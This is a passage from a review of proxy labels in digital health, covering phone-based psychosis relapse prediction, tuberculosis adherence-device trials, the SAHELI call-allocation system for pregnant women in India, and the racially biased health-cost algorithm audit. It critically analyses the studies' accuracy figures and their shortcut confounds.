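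Clinical notes show that a phone's measurements can misrepresent a patient's behaviour. Before one man's relapses, the phone recorded longer sleep, but his clinician noted that he had difficulty sleeping and, later, that he was barely sleeping. The software infers sleep from stillness, darkness, quiet and an unused phone, so it can mistake lying awake for sleeping. Another patient's phone recorded more conversations before each relapse, although she had mostly stopped speaking at the time of one of them. The microphone may have picked up other people's voices. In both cases the model could have detected a real change in the patient's life that was mislabelled as more sleep or more conversation.

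Anomalous days had a median of no missing hours, compared with two on other days, so the model was not simply flagging missing data. But this is partly because Adler and colleagues replaced most missing values with the average for that hour, which makes a patient with missing data look ordinary. A separate feature recorded how much data they had filled in, but it didn't distinguish the anomalies before relapse in the four patients who relapsed more than once. They also left out patients' answers to symptom questions, because those who relapsed had completed too few.

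### Two studies with surveys and phone sensors

Henson and colleagues analysed 63 patients with schizophrenia and 27 healthy controls in the Boston area. They divided the data into surveys, mobility, social contact, a short thinking task, screen time and sleep. A warning required unusual results in two of these categories on the same day. The method had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%, the highest pair among the early schizophrenia studies.

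Those figures count people over the whole study, not days or weeks. They imply that the method flagged about 24 of 27 people who relapsed and 16 who did not. Eleven of the people with a double anomaly were healthy controls. By these numbers, the method gave false alarms for about 40% of the controls but only about one in nine of the patients who stayed well. Henson and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher in controls because many were students with irregular timetables. Either way, two unusual measurements on one day were not specific to psychosis.

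Time in the study could explain some of the method's success. People took part for between three and twelve months, and those who stayed longer had more chances both to relapse and to have an unusual day. Even a method that flagged days at random would therefore tend to pick out people who relapsed. Predicting relapse from only the number of days of data each person supplied would test this. If that worked nearly as well, the sensors would have added little. The analysis also left out 20 of the 83 patients recruited because they supplied less than two weeks of data, so it cannot show how the method works for people who stop early.

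Cohen and colleagues used a similar approach in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal, with 76 patients and 56 healthy controls. Their app, mindLAMP, collected survey responses and data on location, movement and screen use. Twenty patients relapsed, three of them twice. The method found 188 anomalies, 13 of which (6.9%) fell within 30 days of a relapse. Anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times.

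The counts for each site make the overall result less convincing.

| Site | Anomalies | Near a relapse | Anomaly rate near a relapse, relative to other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 63 | 9 | 2.3 times |
| Bangalore | 100 | 3 | 1.0 times |
| Bhopal | 25 | 1 | 2.9 times |

Bangalore had more than half the anomalies but no increase near relapse, and the increase in Bhopal depends on a single anomaly. Boston also had higher rates of both relapses and anomalies, relative to the amount of data collected, than all the sites combined. If the 188 anomalies had fallen at random across the whole dataset, about six would have been near a relapse, compared with nearly eight if they had fallen at random within each site. The 13 observed near a relapse exceed both figures, but part of the apparent success comes from differences between sites.

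Cohen and colleagues tested for differences between sites by shuffling the site labels of the healthy controls, and found none that were significant (p = 0.165). The test compared false alarms in people who cannot relapse, so it does not show that the method detects relapse equally well at every site.

Missing data could also have contributed, because the method used data quality and engagement as inputs. Patients who relapsed completed slightly more of their surveys than other patients (33% against 27%), but they might still have stopped providing data just before relapse. Running the method on data quality alone would show how many of the 13 anomalies depended on gaps in the data. Cohen and colleagues' comparison with a simpler model, based on demographic details and surveys, cannot separate the effect of gaps from that of changes in movement or sleep.

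### Results up to 2026

By January 2026, ten peer-reviewed studies had used machine learning or related AI methods to detect relapse in psychosis. Reported AUCs ranged from about 0.63 to 0.78. Four studies used CrossCheck data and three used data from e-Prevention, a smartwatch project in Athens, so the ten studies cover far fewer than ten independent groups of patients. Researchers have not replicated most of the findings. A later CrossCheck analysis by Lamichhane and colleagues tested each patient with a model trained on the others. The most sensitive model detected 77% of the periods near a relapse, but only 6% of its alerts were correct.

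*Diagnostic digital phenotyping in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (Vecchio, Mifsud and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 142 studies of digital measures, including those from phones and wearables. Relapse models had AUCs of up to about 0.8, but there was no standard method. None of the studies compared changes in digital measures with changes in scores on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale.

The 2025 smartwatch study did make that comparison, in 38 e-Prevention patients with 740 months of data. More severe loss of motivation and withdrawal were associated with less movement while awake, and more severe anxiety and depression with more movement during sleep. The links were weak, and the largest, between heart rate during sleep and hostility, accounted for only about 4% of the variation in symptoms. The researchers ran 100 exploratory tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some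 of the weaker links may be due to chance.

*Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (Tsalkitzis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight e-Prevention patients, all of whom relapsed. One model predicts the next heart measurements, and another estimates the time of day and sleep times from the watch data. Both learn from healthy periods, and the researchers combined the two models' scores. They report an 8% improvement over the winner of an earlier competition, based on a rise from 0.504 to 0.584 in the average of two measures. The AUC of the combined models was 0.50 to 0.51, about the same as guessing.

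The gain came mostly from the other measure, which gives more weight to whether alerts are right. Scores on this measure depend heavily on the share of test days that were relapse days, because guessing would score about that share. The researchers also set the cut-off below the average score for healthy days, so a healthy day with an average score would count as a relapse.

Larger studies from 2026 report better results. In *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis*, Hammoud, Georgiades and colleagues (2026) asked 256 people in England and Wales about their social life for up to 30 days. A model using five completed surveys predicted relapse over the next year with an AUC of 0.83. In the validation data, it flagged everyone who relapsed, but also 42% of those who did not, and 38% of its alerts were correct. How people felt about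 their company, or about being alone, predicted relapse more consistently than whether they were alone.

This model predicts who will relapse within a year, not when, so it depends on differences between people. Living arrangements, on which Hammoud and colleagues had no data, may cause some of these differences. People who live with a supportive family may enjoy their company more and also be less likely to relapse. The researchers have not yet tested the model on an independent sample.

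Salom, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, looked for sudden changes in phone data from 92 people with various mental health conditions. They compared the changes with 40 recorded relapses and obtained an AUC of 0.83. Their model caught 40% of relapses at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 61% at a rate of 10%. Because the participants had different conditions, the result does not show how well the model would work in schizophrenia alone.

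### How many alerts would be right

The CrossCheck patients had 25 relapses in about 2,877 patient-weeks, or about nine per 1,000 patients each week. The table applies the published accuracy figures to 1,000 such patients for one week. This assumes the figures hold for single weeks, although Adler and colleagues measured accuracy by day and Henson and colleagues measured it by person.

| Source of the rates | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
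|---|---|---|---|
| Salom and colleagues, at 5% false alarms | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Salom and colleagues, at 10% false alarms | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| Henson and colleagues | 8 | 248 | 3% |
| Adler and colleagues | 2 | 119 | 2% |

The method with the highest sensitivity produces five times as many false alarms as the first method. At a sensitivity of 61%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.55% for half the alerts to be correct.

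A clinic might reasonably count an alert as correct if it came in the 30 days before a relapse. On a typical day, 3.6% of the CrossCheck patients were in such a period. At that rate, 23% of alerts would be correct with the sensitivity and false alarm rate in the first row. This could be good enough if the clinic responds with a short phone call, but probably not if it changes the patient's medication.

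Some false alarms may also reflect real illness that the label missed. Birnbaum and colleagues checked medical records for the false alarms from a model of patients' Facebook activity and found that many coincided with clinical deterioration. Adler and colleagues raise the same possibility, but had no clinical assessments for the days of their false alarms. An incomplete label can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

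### When patients stop answering

When people don't answer a programme's questions, the data can lack evidence of a relapse as well as its warning signs. In a hypothetical alcohol programme, an app asks each evening about craving and whether the person drank that day. The programme predicts drinking from earlier answers and uses later answers as the label. If people drink on 100 of 1,000 evenings, and answer on 40% of those evenings but 90% of the others, the programme receives 850 answers, 40 of which record a lapse. The apparent lapse rate is 4.7%, less than half the true rate of 10%.

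A model that predicted all 40 reported lapses would seem to have perfect sensitivity, but nobody would know whether it could predict the 60 unreported ones. If the person had also not answered on the previous evenings, the model would have no recent answers to use. Counting every unanswered evening as a lapse would add the missing 60, but also 90 evenings when the person did not drink. A breath or urine test that did not depend on the app could help distinguish the lapses from the evenings without drinking.

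Hammoud and colleagues avoided part of this problem by identifying relapses from interviews and health records, so a relapse could be recorded even if the patient had stopped using the app. But they acknowledge that people who were becoming ill may have answered less often, and that those who also lost contact with their clinical team may have relapsed unnoticed. Participants completed about 14 of 30 daily surveys on average. The accuracy measured for a model that needs five answers may not hold for someone who gives one or none.

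*Evaluating Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis* gives the lower effort of passive sensing as a reason to test watches and fitness trackers. Data can still be missing, because a patient can take off the watch and a clinician may never learn of a relapse that nobody reports.

### What an individual baseline removes

Supporters of anomaly detection argue that comparing patients with themselves removes much of the confounding, because stable differences such as age or usual hours of sleep no longer matter. Adler and colleagues cite interviews in which patients described warning signs that differed greatly between people but were often consistent for each person. For example, one patient may pace at night before each relapse, while another stays in bed.

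There is good reason to prefer individual baselines to a single rule for everyone, but evidence that a patient's patterns repeat from one relapse to the next is limited. Only four of the CrossCheck patients relapsed more than once. One moved less before all three of his relapses. Another had unusual sleep times before each relapse, but not always shifted in the same direction. A third had no feature that changed by even a medium amount.

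An individual baseline also takes time to establish. Adler and colleagues estimate that their model needed about 135 days of a patient's data before it could start distinguishing unusual behaviour near a relapse. A clinic that began monitoring patients when they left hospital would have to wait more than four months, and some patients would relapse before then. As with reply times, an individual baseline also doesn't account for influences that change over time, such as a new job or waning interest in the study.

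### Tests for shortcuts

A model learns a shortcut when it predicts the label from something that accompanies illness in its data but may not elsewhere. Each study fails to rule out at least one possible shortcut that a specific test could check for.

| Study | What the model may have detected | Test that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues | Another event in the month before a relapse | Tune on one relapse and test on a later one |
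| Henson and colleagues | Length of time in the study | Predict from the number of days of data alone |
| Cohen and colleagues | The site, or gaps in the data | Compare days within each site; predict from gaps alone |
| Tsalkitzis and colleagues | Changes in how patients wore the watch | Predict from hours of wear alone |
| Hammoud and colleagues | The clinic or living arrangements | Leave out one clinic at a time; record housing |
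| Salom and colleagues | A new phone, a new job or the season | Count changes in patients who stayed well over the same months |

Splitting the data by person prevents a model from scoring well by recognising patients from its training data. Tsakmaki and colleagues trained a relapse model on smartwatch data from seven patients and repeatedly tested it on randomly chosen parts of the dataset. It had a sensitivity of 99%, and 98% of its alerts were correct. In 30 other patients, these figures fell to 85% and 76%. The model still worked, but the first test had overstated its performance.

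A model with an individual baseline needs training data from the patient it monitors, so developers cannot exclude all of that person's data from training. They can train the model on earlier months and test it on later ones. Splitting the days at random would let the training and test periods overlap, as in the Mumbai adherence study.

Testing a model at a new site can show whether it depends on local habits, phones or ways of recording relapse. Hammoud and colleagues recruited from ten clinical services, so researchers could first train the model on nine and predict relapse in the tenth, repeating this for each service. If accuracy fell sharply, the model had probably learned something specific to the services it was trained on. A stronger test would use a health system with different rules for admission, because the English and Welsh services may share errors in their labels.

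A missing-data baseline uses only the times when data are present or absent, not the answers or sensor readings. If it predicts relapse as well as the full model, the answers and readings have added nothing to the prediction. The gaps may still be relevant, since patients may stop responding because they are becoming ill. Researchers could then compare patients who relapse with patients who stay well after the same number of weeks in the study. If both groups have equally many gaps, study fatigue is the likelier explanation. If gaps increase only before relapse, they may be a useful warning.

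*Speech-based Assessment of Relapse Risk in People With Psychosis*, listed on Clinical Trials Finder, describes a study that began in January 2026. The researchers plan to enrol 360 people, including healthy controls, across six languages and collect weekly recordings for a year. They will carry out separate clinical assessments and store the risk scores without showing them to the treating clinicians. A high score therefore cannot prompt a change of treatment that prevents the predicted relapse and makes a correct warning look false. Participants still have to make the recordings, so the researchers will need to check whether those who stop are more likely to relapse.

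## Randomised trials in which the proxy was acted on

A model could predict every relapse or missed dose correctly and still help no one, because patients may not benefit from the phone call or visit that follows a warning. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to the same patients without the programme of warnings and follow-up, but they can estimate it with a randomised trial. If chance alone decides who joins the programme, the groups are similar at the start, and a later difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the programme.

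A randomised trial can test whether health improves when staff act on a proxy, for example by visiting patients who have stopped opening their pillboxes. It can also test whether health improves when a programme raises the proxy, for example by using alarms to remind patients to open their pillboxes. In both cases, researchers have to measure something other than the proxy, since patients may open their pillboxes more often in response to an alarm without taking more doses.

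Two large programmes have run randomised trials in which they acted on the proxy. One used fixed rules to guide support for tuberculosis patients in five countries. The other used a trained model to choose which mothers in India health workers should phone.

### Tuberculosis trials in five countries

The Adherence Support Coalition to End TB (ASCENT) ran the trials of pillboxes and text-message labels that produced the dose records Alacapa and colleagues analysed. The hypothesis in the ISRCTN registry entry for four of the trials, *Adherence Support Coalition to End TB (ASCENT)*, was that daily monitoring, with more support for patients who needed it, would reduce poor treatment outcomes compared with usual care.

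The researchers randomised whole health facilities, partly so that staff would not use the new methods on patients in the comparison group. *Digital Adherence Technologies and Differentiated Care for Tuberculosis Treatment* reports that 32 of the 64 facilities in the Philippines were in the intervention group, and that 16 of those used labels. In Ethiopia, the researchers divided 78 facilities equally between pillboxes, labels and usual care. In Ukraine, they tested only pillboxes, because the labels required combination tablets that were not available there.

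Support increased with the number of days without a signal. The Ethiopian rules were as follows:

1. If no signal arrived by 11 a.m., the system sent the patient a text message.
2. After one or two missed doses, staff phoned the patient or the person supporting their treatment.
3. After five missed doses in a row, or repeated gaps, a community health worker visited the patient's home.
4. After more than 14 missed doses in a row, or repeated gaps of one to two weeks, the patient switched to taking each dose in front of an observer.

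Simple counts, rather than a prediction model, triggered every step in these trials. The trials therefore tested only whether patients benefit when staff act on the kind of record such models learn from.

The table combines Alacapa and colleagues' figures on recorded doses with the numbers of patients and deaths from *Rates and Risk Factors for On-Treatment Mortality Among a Cohort of Adults* (Tadesse, Maraba and colleagues, 2025). The deaths include those of patients who received usual care.

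| Country | Adults, all groups | Days logged by pillbox | Days logged by label | Staff entries for pillbox users made over a week late | Died during treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 3,827 | 90% | 81% | 30% | 3.4% |
| Philippines | 6,459 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 2.9% |
| South Africa | 4,103 | 88% | 62% (51 patients) | 44% | 7.1% |
| Tanzania | 6,442 | 91% | 84% | 32% | 9.6% |
| Ukraine | 2,968 | 82% | Not used | 52% | 9.9% |

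Tanzania had the most complete dose records but one of the highest death rates, while the Philippines had less complete records and the lowest death rate. Because the countries also differ in patients' ages, HIV infection and methods of diagnosis, only the randomised comparison within each country can show the devices' effect.

### Treatment outcomes did not improve

Tadesse, Maraba and colleagues report that the devices had no effect on treatment outcomes in any of the five countries. The Ethiopian trial is particularly informative because it followed patients for a year from the start of treatment, while the other four did not measure recurrence after treatment ended.

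In the Ethiopian trial, unfavourable outcomes were death, loss to follow-up, treatment failure, a switch to treatment for drug-resistant disease, and the return of tuberculosis. Among 3,858 adults, an estimated 7.4% of those given pillboxes had such an outcome, compared with 7.7% of those given labels and 7.3% of those given usual care. After adjustment, the risk was 1.0 percentage point higher with pillboxes than with usual care (margin of error from 1.2 points lower to 3.1 points higher) and 0.4 points higher with labels (from 1.8 points lower to 2.6 points higher).

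The researchers had designed the trial to detect a one-third reduction, expecting 17% to 20% of patients in usual care to do badly, but only 7.3% did. A one-third reduction from that rate would be about 2.4 percentage points, which lies outside both margins of error, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. A smaller benefit is still possible.

Looking for recurrence also matters because a clinic can record treatment as completed without proof of a cure. The Ethiopian team tried to collect a sputum sample at 12 months from patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by a laboratory, and to test it for the bacteria. It asked the other patients whether they had restarted treatment. More than a fifth of patients in the pillbox and usual-care groups had no 12-month result, mostly because the team could not reach them, so it had to estimate their outcomes statistically.

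One secondary result favoured the labels, with eight patients lost to follow-up compared with 13 in the pillbox group and 21 in usual care. But five of the 21 came from one clinic whose area included a shelter for vulnerable people, and without that clinic the difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer patients in usual care had phones, so staff may also have recorded some deaths in that group as losses because they could not reach the family.

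### Why better monitoring may not have helped

Usual care left little room for improvement in Ethiopia, where about 95% of patients in every group were cured or completed treatment. The usual-care group had 86 unfavourable outcomes, including 40 deaths and 21 losses to follow-up. Even if the devices had prevented every loss to follow-up, unfavourable outcomes would have fallen by only about a quarter. Deaths from tuberculosis tend to occur in the first two months of treatment, when a patient may be too ill for a reminder to make much difference.

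There was more room for improvement in Tanzania and Ukraine, where about one patient in ten died, but deaths there were strongly related to age and HIV. In Tanzania, deaths were also more common among patients without a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. Tadesse, Maraba and colleagues suggest that some of the patients without confirmation may have had another serious illness, which a pillbox could not help treat.

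Weak follow-up is another possible explanation. In the Philippines, health authorities moved tuberculosis staff to COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. Ukraine had staff cuts and then the Russian invasion, and South Africa had frequent power cuts. When staff in the Philippines entered a dose for a pillbox user, they typically did so 12 days after it was due. By then, a warning that the patient had stopped treatment would have been of little use. The delay may reflect repeated attempts to phone the patient rather than neglect.

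The results from Ethiopia suggest that weak follow-up does not fully explain the lack of improvement in outcomes. Staff there typically entered doses within two or three days, the fastest of the five countries, yet outcomes did not improve there either. Results were similar when the Ethiopian researchers excluded patients who had started using the device late or stopped using it early.

The proxy may also have been poor. If nonadherent patients open the box or send the code anyway, staff don't know to phone them. The ASCENT trials cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not test patients for the drug. But in the urine-test studies described earlier, pillboxes were much more accurate in China than phone calls were in India. If a poor proxy were the main problem, one might expect pillboxes to have helped more than labels in ASCENT, but neither improved outcomes.

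The Ethiopian results fit best with a combination of good usual care and deaths that better adherence could not have prevented. That would be a different problem from proxy failure. Box openings could still be a reasonable proxy for doses, but more openings would not lead to more cures because most patients were already taking enough medicine.

### Trials that raised the number of openings

The Ethiopian trial did not measure adherence in usual care, so it cannot show whether the devices increased the number of doses taken. *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that also measured adherence in the control group, using pillboxes with the reminders switched off. A South African trial did the same. In both trials, patients with reminders opened their boxes more often, and their adherence by this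 measure averaged 89%, but neither trial found evidence of fewer unfavourable outcomes.

These two trials come closest to addressing the third question, whether stronger optimisation widens the gap between proxy and construct. They compared weaker and stronger efforts to increase box openings. Openings rose with the stronger effort, but without a detectable benefit to health. Showing that the gap had widened would also have required urine tests in both groups. Patients with silent boxes might more often take out several days' tablets at once, so openings could differ even if both groups took every tablet. Alternatively, the reminders may have increased the doses taken, but by too little to affect recovery.

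A systematic review cited by Alacapa and colleagues, which pooled trials of different digital devices, similarly found better adherence but mixed effects on treatment outcomes. Video, which lets staff see a patient take the tablet, helped in high-income settings, while pillboxes and text messages had no consistent benefit in poorer countries. This difference may partly reflect the settings, since video needs a good phone and connection. When a trial uses the device it is testing to measure adherence, a pooled improvement in adherence is partly an improvement in the proxy.

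In a trial in Tibet, a programme that included a pillbox improved outcomes, mainly because fewer patients were lost to follow-up. *Effectiveness of a comprehensive package based on electronic medication monitors* (Wei, Hicks and Zhang, 2024) tested pillboxes with voice reminders, together with health education and individual support. Patients who struggled with the pillbox switched to video. Only 73% of patients in usual care had a favourable outcome, so there was far more room for improvement than in Ethiopia. The trial tested the whole package, so it cannot show how much the pillbox contributed.

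*Digital adherence technology for tuberculosis treatment supervision* (Cattamanchi, Crowder and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Uganda in which clinics switched from usual care to a version of 99DOTS at randomly chosen times. The median share of doses confirmed by patients fell from 71% in the first month to 46% in the sixth. With staff entries included, the median share over the whole treatment was above 99%. In an analysis restricted to patients who received the intervention as planned, about half of the total, fewer were lost to follow-up. But people who have a phone and agree to use it every day may be easier to keep in contact with anyway, so randomisation does not fully protect that analysis from bias.

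### How SAHELI chooses whom to phone

In the tuberculosis programmes, staff followed fixed rules. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, an Indian system that maximises a proxy directly. It was built for ARMMAN, a non-profit that sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message each week. About 22% of participants drop out within three months. Health workers can phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening, and from April 2022 SAHELI chose which ones. The programme has served more than 350,000 mothers. Like many clinical programmes, it records a behaviour, has too few staff, and uses a model to decide who gets their attention, although it does not concern relapse or prescribed treatment.

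SAHELI treats the choice of which women to phone as a restless bandit problem. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the planner has to choose which of many arms to pull. Here each woman is an arm, and phoning her counts as pulling it. The problem is restless because women may start or stop listening even if nobody phones them.

Each week, a woman counts as engaging if she has listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The planner receives a reward of 1 for each engaging woman and 0 for each other woman. Each woman has four probabilities of engaging next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaging now and whether she gets a call. The planner makes at most K calls a week, chosen to maximise total future reward.

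Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once is impractical, so SAHELI gives each woman a priority score called the Whittle index. Suppose the planner received an extra reward λ every week it left a woman alone. A small λ would not be worth giving up a useful call for, but a large one would. The index is the λ at which calling and not calling are equally good:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call).

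Here s is the woman's current state, and Q is the total expected reward from each choice, including the extra λ. The women with the K highest indices receive calls.

A woman's priority for a call rises if the call's effect is likely to last, as an invented example shows. Two women are not listening, and each has a 10% chance of listening next week without a call and a 50% chance with one, so a call adds 0.4 expected weeks of listening next week for either of them. Once listening, the first woman has an 80% chance of continuing each week, and the second has a 50% chance. If nobody phones them again, the share of the gain that carries over into each following week is the chance of continuing minus the 10% chance of listening after a week without listening. This share is 70% for the first woman, which gives a total gain of 0.4 / (1 − 0.7), or 1.3 weeks. For the second woman, it is 40% and the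 total is 0.7 weeks, so the first should get the call.

This calculation does not include health, so a woman with severe anaemia has no higher priority than a healthy woman whose listening would increase as much after a call. A woman earns the full reward if she leaves the phone playing on a table, but none if she hangs up after 20 seconds, even if she has already learned the same advice from a nurse.

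### Training the model on its decisions

SAHELI has to estimate the four probabilities from a woman's registration details, such as age, education, income and whether she owns the phone. In the original two-stage method, developers train a neural network to predict the probabilities as accurately as possible, then calculate the indices from its predictions. Accuracy is an imperfect target because a small error for a woman near the cut-off can change who gets a call, while a large error for a woman far down the list may not.

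Decision-focused learning trains the network on the result of its choices instead:

1. The network predicts the four probabilities for each woman.
2. The system calculates the indices and chooses whom to call.
3. Using past records, it estimates how much listening those choices would have produced.
4. It adjusts the network to increase that estimate.

The last step requires every stage to respond smoothly to small changes. The chain rule then gives the effect of a network weight on estimated listening as the product of four effects: that of the weight on the probabilities, of the probabilities on the indices, of the indices on the choice of women, and of that choice on estimated listening. The method therefore optimises the proxy more directly than the two-stage method does.

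In a pilot, 23,003 women were assigned to calls chosen by a two-stage version of the bandit, calls made in a simple rotation, or no calls. The researchers counted engagement drops, meaning how far the number of women listening each week fell below the number at the start. After seven weeks, the bandit group had 32% fewer drops than the group without calls (p = 0.044, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the calls had no effect). The rotation group had 5% fewer drops than the group without calls, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that the bandit beat the rotation was weaker (p = 0.098).

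A second trial compared the two ways of training the model. It had three groups of 3,000 women. Health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks to each of two groups, and the third received no calls. By the end, the group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Compared with this group, the two-stage method prevented 181 drops and decision-focused learning prevented 560. The two-stage method therefore gained about one extra week of listening for every ten calls, and decision-focused learning gained about one for every three.

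Optimising the proxy more strongly therefore produced much more listening with the same number of calls. This is half of the evidence the third question requires. The trial did not measure health in the two groups, so it could not show whether the extra listening brought a proportionate benefit.

### Whether more listening changed behaviour

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier randomised trial in which the recorded messages improved mothers' knowledge and babies' birth weight. This gave some reason to expect a benefit from SAHELI's calls, but the trial tested the effect of receiving the messages, and the calls can only persuade women who already receive the messages to listen to more of them.

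The 2024 study looked for a health effect among 60,464 women and did not establish one. The researchers chose women whose listening had risen after a call, relative to that of other women, and matched each with a similar woman from the control group, whether or not that woman's listening had risen. The final comparison had 218 of these pairs. This method favours the called group, because listening can also rise for reasons other than the call, such as a new interest in the baby's health. Even so, the differences in survey answers were not statistically significant.

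A second study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), included 34,453 women in three cohorts. The algorithm is designed to pick women whose listening is likely to respond to a call, so comparing the called women with the whole control group would have been unfair. The researchers therefore ran the algorithm on the control group too and listed the women it would have selected, but nobody phoned them. They then paired called women with women on this list when their Whittle indices differed by less than 0.01.

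| Stage | Called group | Control list |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Took the live call | 3,469 | No call made |
| Gave birth after the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

Before this selection, the researchers had removed inactive participants, which left 19,970 women. A woman was eligible for a call only if she had answered at least one message in the previous four weeks, which showed that her number still worked. The trial therefore cannot show whether calls help women who have already stopped answering.

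Listening fell by 8.5% on the control list and rose by 3.6% in the called group. The survey results that Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise come from the first two cohorts. The table shows these and some others from the same survey.

| Answer | Called | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes calcium after the birth | 30.6% | 24.4% | 0.041 |
| Takes iron after the birth | 28.3% | 23.4% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 83.6% | 76.6% | 0.008 |
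| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.4% | 83.6% | 0.99 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 82.7% | 83.6% | 0.78 |
| Says a baby should be fed at night | 96.2% | 98.2% | 0.10 |
| Says she listened to the messages regularly | 72.8% | 71.3% | 0.66 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe the first three results as statistically significant improvements, although the result for iron does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Verma and colleagues go further and conclude that greater engagement led directly to healthier behaviour.

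Both claims are weakened by the number of comparisons, since the survey produced 22 in these two cohorts. Two had p-values below 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, about one would do so by chance, and the probability of two or more would be roughly 30%. None of the results meets the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0023, which is 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. This correction is strict, especially when answers are related, so missing the threshold does not prove that the calls had no effect. The called group scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions, a slight tendency in the expected direction. But the difference in night feeding, which favoured the control group, was almost as strong statistically as the difference in iron use.

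The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret as a sign that mothers knew an important fact about their babies, which is how Dasgupta and colleagues treat it. The survey scored an answer as correct only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, the usual threshold for low birth weight, so a mother who accurately reported 2.3 kg would score zero. In both groups, 99% of women said they knew the weight, so the difference between the groups reflects the babies' weights rather than their mothers' knowledge.

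The difference in low birth weight, 16% with the calls against 23% without, seems at least as likely to be due to chance, or to a difference between the women in each group who answered the survey, as to the calls. It would be a large effect for one phone call, and the two groups had taken almost the same amounts of iron and calcium in pregnancy. The earlier trial of the messages does make some effect on birth weight plausible, and a reduction of this size would matter far more than better recall.

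The third cohort, which included more than a third of the registered women, showed no significant difference between the groups. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that its members listened more even without calls, so extra listening may have taught them little. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results, and a new trial would have to test it.

The survey comparison also has a selection problem. In the called group, the researchers surveyed only women who had taken the live call, which 23% of those selected had not. They could not exclude women from the control group who would have missed such a call, because nobody had phoned them. Women who pick up a call from a health worker may also be more likely to take supplements. The bias may be modest, since everyone surveyed in either group had to answer a phone call. Matching on the Whittle index does not remove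 it, because the index reflects how a call is expected to affect a woman's listening, not whether she can afford calcium tablets or get to a clinic.

The supplement results also depend on what women told an interviewer. The interviewers did not know which group a woman belonged to, which prevents one source of bias. But a woman who had recently spoken to a health worker from the programme might be more likely to give the recommended answer. Counting tablets or testing blood in a random sample of the women would have helped check their answers.

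If supplement use did improve, the live calls could have caused the improvement directly rather than by getting women to listen more. During a call, a health worker can answer questions and reassure the woman, and may mention supplements. The called women were barely more likely than the others to say they listened regularly, which gives little support to listening as the cause. Researchers could test this by giving another group live calls of the same length that did not encourage listening.

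The study also cannot show that choosing whom to call with the model affected health, because the control group received no calls. Calling the same number of women in rotation might have improved supplement use just as much. It might even have improved it more, if the women whose listening increases most in response to a call are not the ones who most need health advice.

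## What happens once predictions steer care

A trial of a system like SAHELI lasts weeks or months, but a clinic that adopts a model may use it for years. During that time, staff give some patients more care because of their scores, and the outcomes of that care enter the data for the next model. Patients and staff may also learn what raises a score and what happens when it rises.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

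The best-documented failure of a proxy label in deployed health care involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited the algorithm, and Guerdan and colleagues and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed the audit's data. The case does not involve relapse or behavioural data from phones. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

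The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Health systems then treat predicted cost as a measure of need. The hospital in the audit automatically selected patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is itself an imperfect proxy for health because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, among patients with the same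 score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm nevertheless predicted its label about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a developer who checked the predictions only against costs would have found little wrong. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes could reduce the care Black patients receive.

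To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

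| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and admissions | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

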